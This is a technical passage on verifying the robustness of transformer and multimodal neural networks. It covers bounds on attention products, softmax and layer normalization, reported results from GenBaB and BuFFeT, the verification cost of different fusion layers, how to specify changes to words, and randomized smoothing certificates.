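There can be far fewer case distinctions than products, because many products share a factor. Each query entry in the small transformer appears in 17 products. A counterexample gives that entry a single value a, so the bent planes for all 17 products can use the same ReLU(x − a). Similarly, each weight appears in 16 products with value entries. To refine every product in the layer, 816 ReLUs for the query entries and 867 for the weights would be enough, which is still a large number for a solver that works by case analysis.

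Errors also accumulate before the softmax. Each score in the example adds 16 products and divides the sum by √16 = 4. If every query and key entry has a range of width w, the initial error in the score can be as large as 16 × (w²/4) / 4 = w². This bound is 0.01 for w = 0.1 and 1 for w = 1, and an error of 1 in the score changes its exponential by a factor of about 2.7.

Fewer first-layer products need bounding when a query lets only one token change. Both factors of a score product vary only where that token attends to itself, which happens in 48 products. Both factors of a weight-value product vary only where the value vector belongs to that token, which adds another 816. The other first-layer products have at least one constant factor, so they are linear. By the second layer, attention has spread the change to every token, and this advantage disappears.

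### Bounding softmax as a whole

With only two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid:

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = sigmoid(s₁ − s₂).

The two-neuron network from the complete run, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x), is therefore the sum of two attention weights. That run needed three refinements to prove that the sum is at most 1.06. A verifier that detects the softmax can add the linear constraint that the weights sum to 1, which proves the property without refinement.

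Treating the operations of softmax separately can lose a great deal of precision. Suppose that both scores lie between −1 and 1. The exponential of the first then lies between 0.368 and 2.718, and the sum of both exponentials between 0.736 and 5.437. Dividing these ranges allows a weight of up to 3.69, although the true maximum is 0.881. The problem is that the same exponential appears above and below the fraction line. Dividing both by it gives

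p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)),

where plain ranges give the exact maximum. For more tokens, the denominator contains one exponential for every other token. The small transformer would then need 13,872 exponentials instead of 867, but no products for the division.

This form also gives a convex lower bound on a weight, because replacing the exponentials in the denominator with secants gives a linear upper bound on the denominator, and the reciprocal of that upper bound is convex. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) develops convex bounds of this general type. Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett worked on both that paper and the refinement loop for sigmoids.

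*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs, given a range for each input score and a fixed coefficient for each output. CROWN-style verifiers instead relax the softmax first and apply the coefficients afterwards.

Suppose the coefficients are 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Three methods give different lower bounds on the weighted sum:

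| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each weight | 0.466 |
| Separate ranges, with the weights summing to 1 | 0.579 |
| Exact minimum | 0.636 |

The exact minimum is easy to find because it always occurs with each score at one end of its range. If all scores but one are fixed and t is the exponential of the remaining score, the weighted sum has the form (A + c·t) / (B + t), which either always rises or always falls as t increases. At the minimum, tokens with coefficients above the result have their lowest scores, and tokens with coefficients below it have their highest. So a program can sort the coefficients and try each place to split the list in two. For 17 tokens, this means trying at most 18 combinations instead of all 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

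In the example, the first two scores are 0 and the third is 1, which gives (2 + 1) / (1 + 1 + e) ≈ 0.636. This bound is exact for a single softmax whose scores can vary independently. In a real network the scores depend on the same inputs, so the bound on the whole network can be loose. A refinement loop could start from these tighter bounds, but it would still need product lemmas or smaller score ranges when the proof fails.

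### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean m of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

(x_i − m) / √(variance + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The layer usually then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds a constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, so only the division is difficult.

For a vector with two entries, let h be half the difference between them. The first output is h / √(h² + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵, it is 0 when the entries are equal and 0.953 when h is 0.01, so the function is very steep when the vector has little variance. If h can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the denominator lies between 0.0032 and 0.0105. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately therefore allows outputs up to 3.16, although the true output can never exceed 1.

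Removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization makes it affine, and some studies verify transformers simplified this way. This changes the model, so their results may not carry over to transformers with full layer normalization.

### What verifiers have proved about transformers

The most informative results for the refinement question come from GenBaB, which splits the ranges of neurons and can also split the factors of a product. Shi and colleagues trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images, with one or two layers and three or six heads. These models contain products, divisions, squares, square roots, exponentials and ReLUs. As in their sigmoid and tanh tests on such images, each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and they left out images that were too easy or impossible to verify:

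| Layers, heads | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

DeepT, a verifier specialized for transformers, does not split. GenBaB proved 242 of the 300 remaining images robust, compared with 22 without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs gave 235 proofs, so also splitting the nonlinear functions in attention and normalization added only seven.

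This suggests that a refinement loop for attention might add little on such networks if the verifier already treats the ReLUs exactly. The evidence is limited to small networks and tiny pixel changes. The errors in products grow with the widths of both factors, so attention could matter more for larger input regions. GenBaB also splits one neuron at a time, while a refinement loop can add bounds to many products in one round.

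GenBaB's preparation also takes more time and space when it has to handle products. Computing its table of splitting points took 746 seconds for a vision transformer, compared with 49 for a sigmoid network. The table for functions of two variables takes up 800 MB, compared with 4 MB for functions of one variable, even though its grid is ten times coarser.

Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB on three networks from the study by Wei and colleagues. Each has a single self-attention layer and classifies MNIST digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.02. These are the numbers of images proved robust, out of 500:

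| Network | Convex softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The convex bounds beat unsplit α,β-CROWN only on the largest network, so better softmax bounds can matter there. That network also has the most room for improvement, since GenBaB verified fewer than half of the images for which the attack found no violation.

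**Text classifiers.** Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bounds on products of queries and keys. The earlier verifier of Shi and colleagues used one upper plane and one lower plane for each product. Liu and colleagues add the second plane on each side and write the smaller of two upper planes U₁ and U₂ as

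U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Keeping this ReLU for every product would make the problem too large, so they replace it with a linear lower bound α·(U₁ − U₂), with α between 0 and 1. This gives the plane (1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂. For factors between 0 and 1, the plane is (1 − α)·x + α·y, which is sound for every allowed α.

The paper's method, BuFFeT, has two versions. One chooses α by a fixed rule, and the other tunes it by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out. Neither uses counterexamples, so "refinement" in the title means tuning the planes rather than running a CEGAR loop.

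The fixed rule chooses a plane by comparing how far U₁ − U₂ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. With the published formulas, U₁ − U₂ always ranges from −w_x·w_y to w_x·w_y, so every comparison is a tie, and the stated rule doesn't cover ties. For factors between 0 and 1, for example, the difference is x − y, which ranges from −1 to 1. Any benefit of this version must therefore come from the way the program breaks ties or from tighter ranges than the formulas give.

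Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten models that classify the sentiment of film and business reviews. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, they searched for the largest change to one word's vector that they could prove would not change the label. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the older verifier. With six layers, the tuned version verified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the older verifier could, and the version with the fixed rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times.

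These are best cases rather than averages, though the tuned version did worse than the older verifier on only one task. The eight standard transformers use normalization without the standard deviation. The comparison also leaves out α,β-CROWN. GenBaB's extension of that verifier already tunes a mixture of the same two planes for each product, so the experiments don't show an advance over that extension.

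### Fusing two kinds of input

A multimodal network combines inputs of different kinds, such as an image and a sentence or a camera picture and distance measurements. Separate encoders usually turn each input into vectors first. The step that combines them, known as fusion, determines which nonlinear functions the verifier has to add. Let u be an image vector and t a text vector:

| Fusion | Formula | Nonlinear functions it adds |
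|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | W₁u + W₂t + b | none |
| Gating | g·u + (1 − g)·t, where g is a sigmoid | one sigmoid and one product per entry |
| Cross-attention | queries from the text, keys and values from the image | the same as ordinary attention |
| Normalized similarity | u·t / (‖u‖·‖t‖) | products, squares, square roots and a division |

Concatenation followed by an affine layer needs no new lemma. If the encoders and the later layers contain only ReLUs, sigmoids and tanhs, the existing refinement loop applies in principle, though the network is larger because it contains both encoders.

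**Gating** controls how much the network relies on each input. Writing it as t + g·(u − t) requires one product per entry instead of two. The sigmoid refinement handles g, and the bent planes handle the product.

LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step, contain the same combination of sigmoids and products. On an LSTM for MNIST, GenBaB proved 84 images robust, compared with 82 without splitting and an upper limit of 98. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, it proved only 20 and 14 of 100 images robust. Gates can therefore remain hard to verify even when a verifier can split every nonlinear function. However, an LSTM applies its gates repeatedly, while a fusion layer may use them only once.

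Cross-attention is simpler if only one input can change. With eight text tokens, 17 image tokens, three heads and 16 entries per head, a layer in which both inputs vary has 6,528 products of query and key entries and another 6,528 products of weights and value entries. If the text is fixed and has not yet mixed with the image, the queries are constant. The scores are then linear in the keys, and only the second group of products needs bounds. If the image is fixed instead, the keys and values are constant, and neither group needs bounds.

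**Normalized similarity** is the usual way to match images with captions, as in OpenAI's model CLIP. To classify an image, such a model compares its vector with the vectors of several fixed captions and chooses the most similar. The property that caption A always beats caption B looks highly nonlinear, but the length of the image vector affects both similarities equally. If t_A and t_B have length 1, A beats B exactly when

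u · (t_A − t_B) > 0.

This is linear in u, so the verifier can drop the normalization. A property with a fixed threshold, such as a similarity of at least 0.8, still depends on the length of u. It becomes u·t ≥ 0.8·‖u‖, which involves squares and a square root but no products of different variables. If the text can change too, u·t again contains such products.

These simplifications help only with the fusion step. The image encoder in a model like CLIP can be a large transformer, with many more products than the fusion layer. The tests of GenBaB, BuFFeT and the convex softmax bounds each used networks with only one kind of input, so they provide no direct evidence about fusion.

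### Specifying changes to images and words together

For an image, the input region usually limits how much each pixel can change. Text has no equivalent of a small change in a pixel's value, because a sentence changes by whole words.

A simple specification lists the allowed replacements for each word. Suppose a sentence has five words that can change, and each has three synonyms. Counting the original word, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sentences. If at most two words may change at once, the number falls to 1 + 15 + 90 = 106. The verifier can run a separate query for each sentence, holding the text constant and letting only the pixels vary. This represents the text changes exactly, but the number of queries grows quickly for long sentences.

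The alternative is to put the choice of word into the formula. Each word has a vector of numbers, its embedding, so a position with four options has the embedding

e = b₀E₀ + b₁E₁ + b₂E₂ + b₃E₃,

where each b is 0 or 1 and they add up to 1. The limit of two changes is also linear, since it says that the five values of b₀ add up to at least 3. A solver can begin by letting each b take any value between 0 and 1, and later split the query into cases where b is 0 or 1.

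This relaxation can produce a new kind of spurious counterexample. The solver might return an embedding halfway between two words, and running the network on it could confirm a violation even though no sentence produces that embedding. Replay must therefore start from actual words. Refinement must split the choice of word, because tighter bounds on the activations cannot exclude a violation that is real at that embedding.

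The shape of the relaxed region also affects which inputs a proof covers. If two possible words have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mixtures form a line segment on which the entries always add up to 1. Giving each entry its own range from 0 to 1 produces a square, where the sum can be anything from 0 to 2. BuFFeT's tests use a ball around the original embedding. A proof for the ball covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside it, and also covers many points that correspond to no word.

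None of these regions covers every change to a sentence. Adding or removing a word changes the number of tokens, and therefore the number of products in the formula, so each sentence length needs its own query. The listed replacements must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If a question about a street scene changes from "Is the light red?" to "Is the light green?", the network should change its answer, so a proof that it never does would reveal a fault.

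Separate limits for each input can also allow combinations that never occur. Fog affects both a car's camera and its laser distance sensor. If the specification lets their readings vary independently, it includes cases where the image shows dense fog but the distance readings are unaffected. Wu and colleagues describe fog in images with a trained generator. A generator that produces both sensors' readings from the same latent variables could keep them consistent, but the proof would then depend on how well the generator had learned the relationship between them.

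### Proofs and statistical certificates

Some certificates for large networks are statistical rather than deterministic. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and at least a fraction p of all noisy copies would receive the winning label, the vote cannot change for any input within a distance of

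σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, the distance is about 2.33σ.

The program estimates p from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network. Wu and colleagues contrast their work with Eric Wong and Kolter's earlier work on learned image changes, which used randomized smoothing and gave probabilistic guarantees.

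Smoothing only requires running the network, so attention, layer normalization and fusion need no special treatment, and it can be applied to networks far too large for a refinement loop. But the formula above assumes Gaussian noise, so handling changes to words requires a different type of noise and a different guarantee.

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee than refinement. If 10,000 random image–text pairs from a region include no violations, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of the pairs in the region are violations, but an attacker needs only one. A finished refinement run would rule out every violation in the region, provided that the bounds and the arithmetic are sound.
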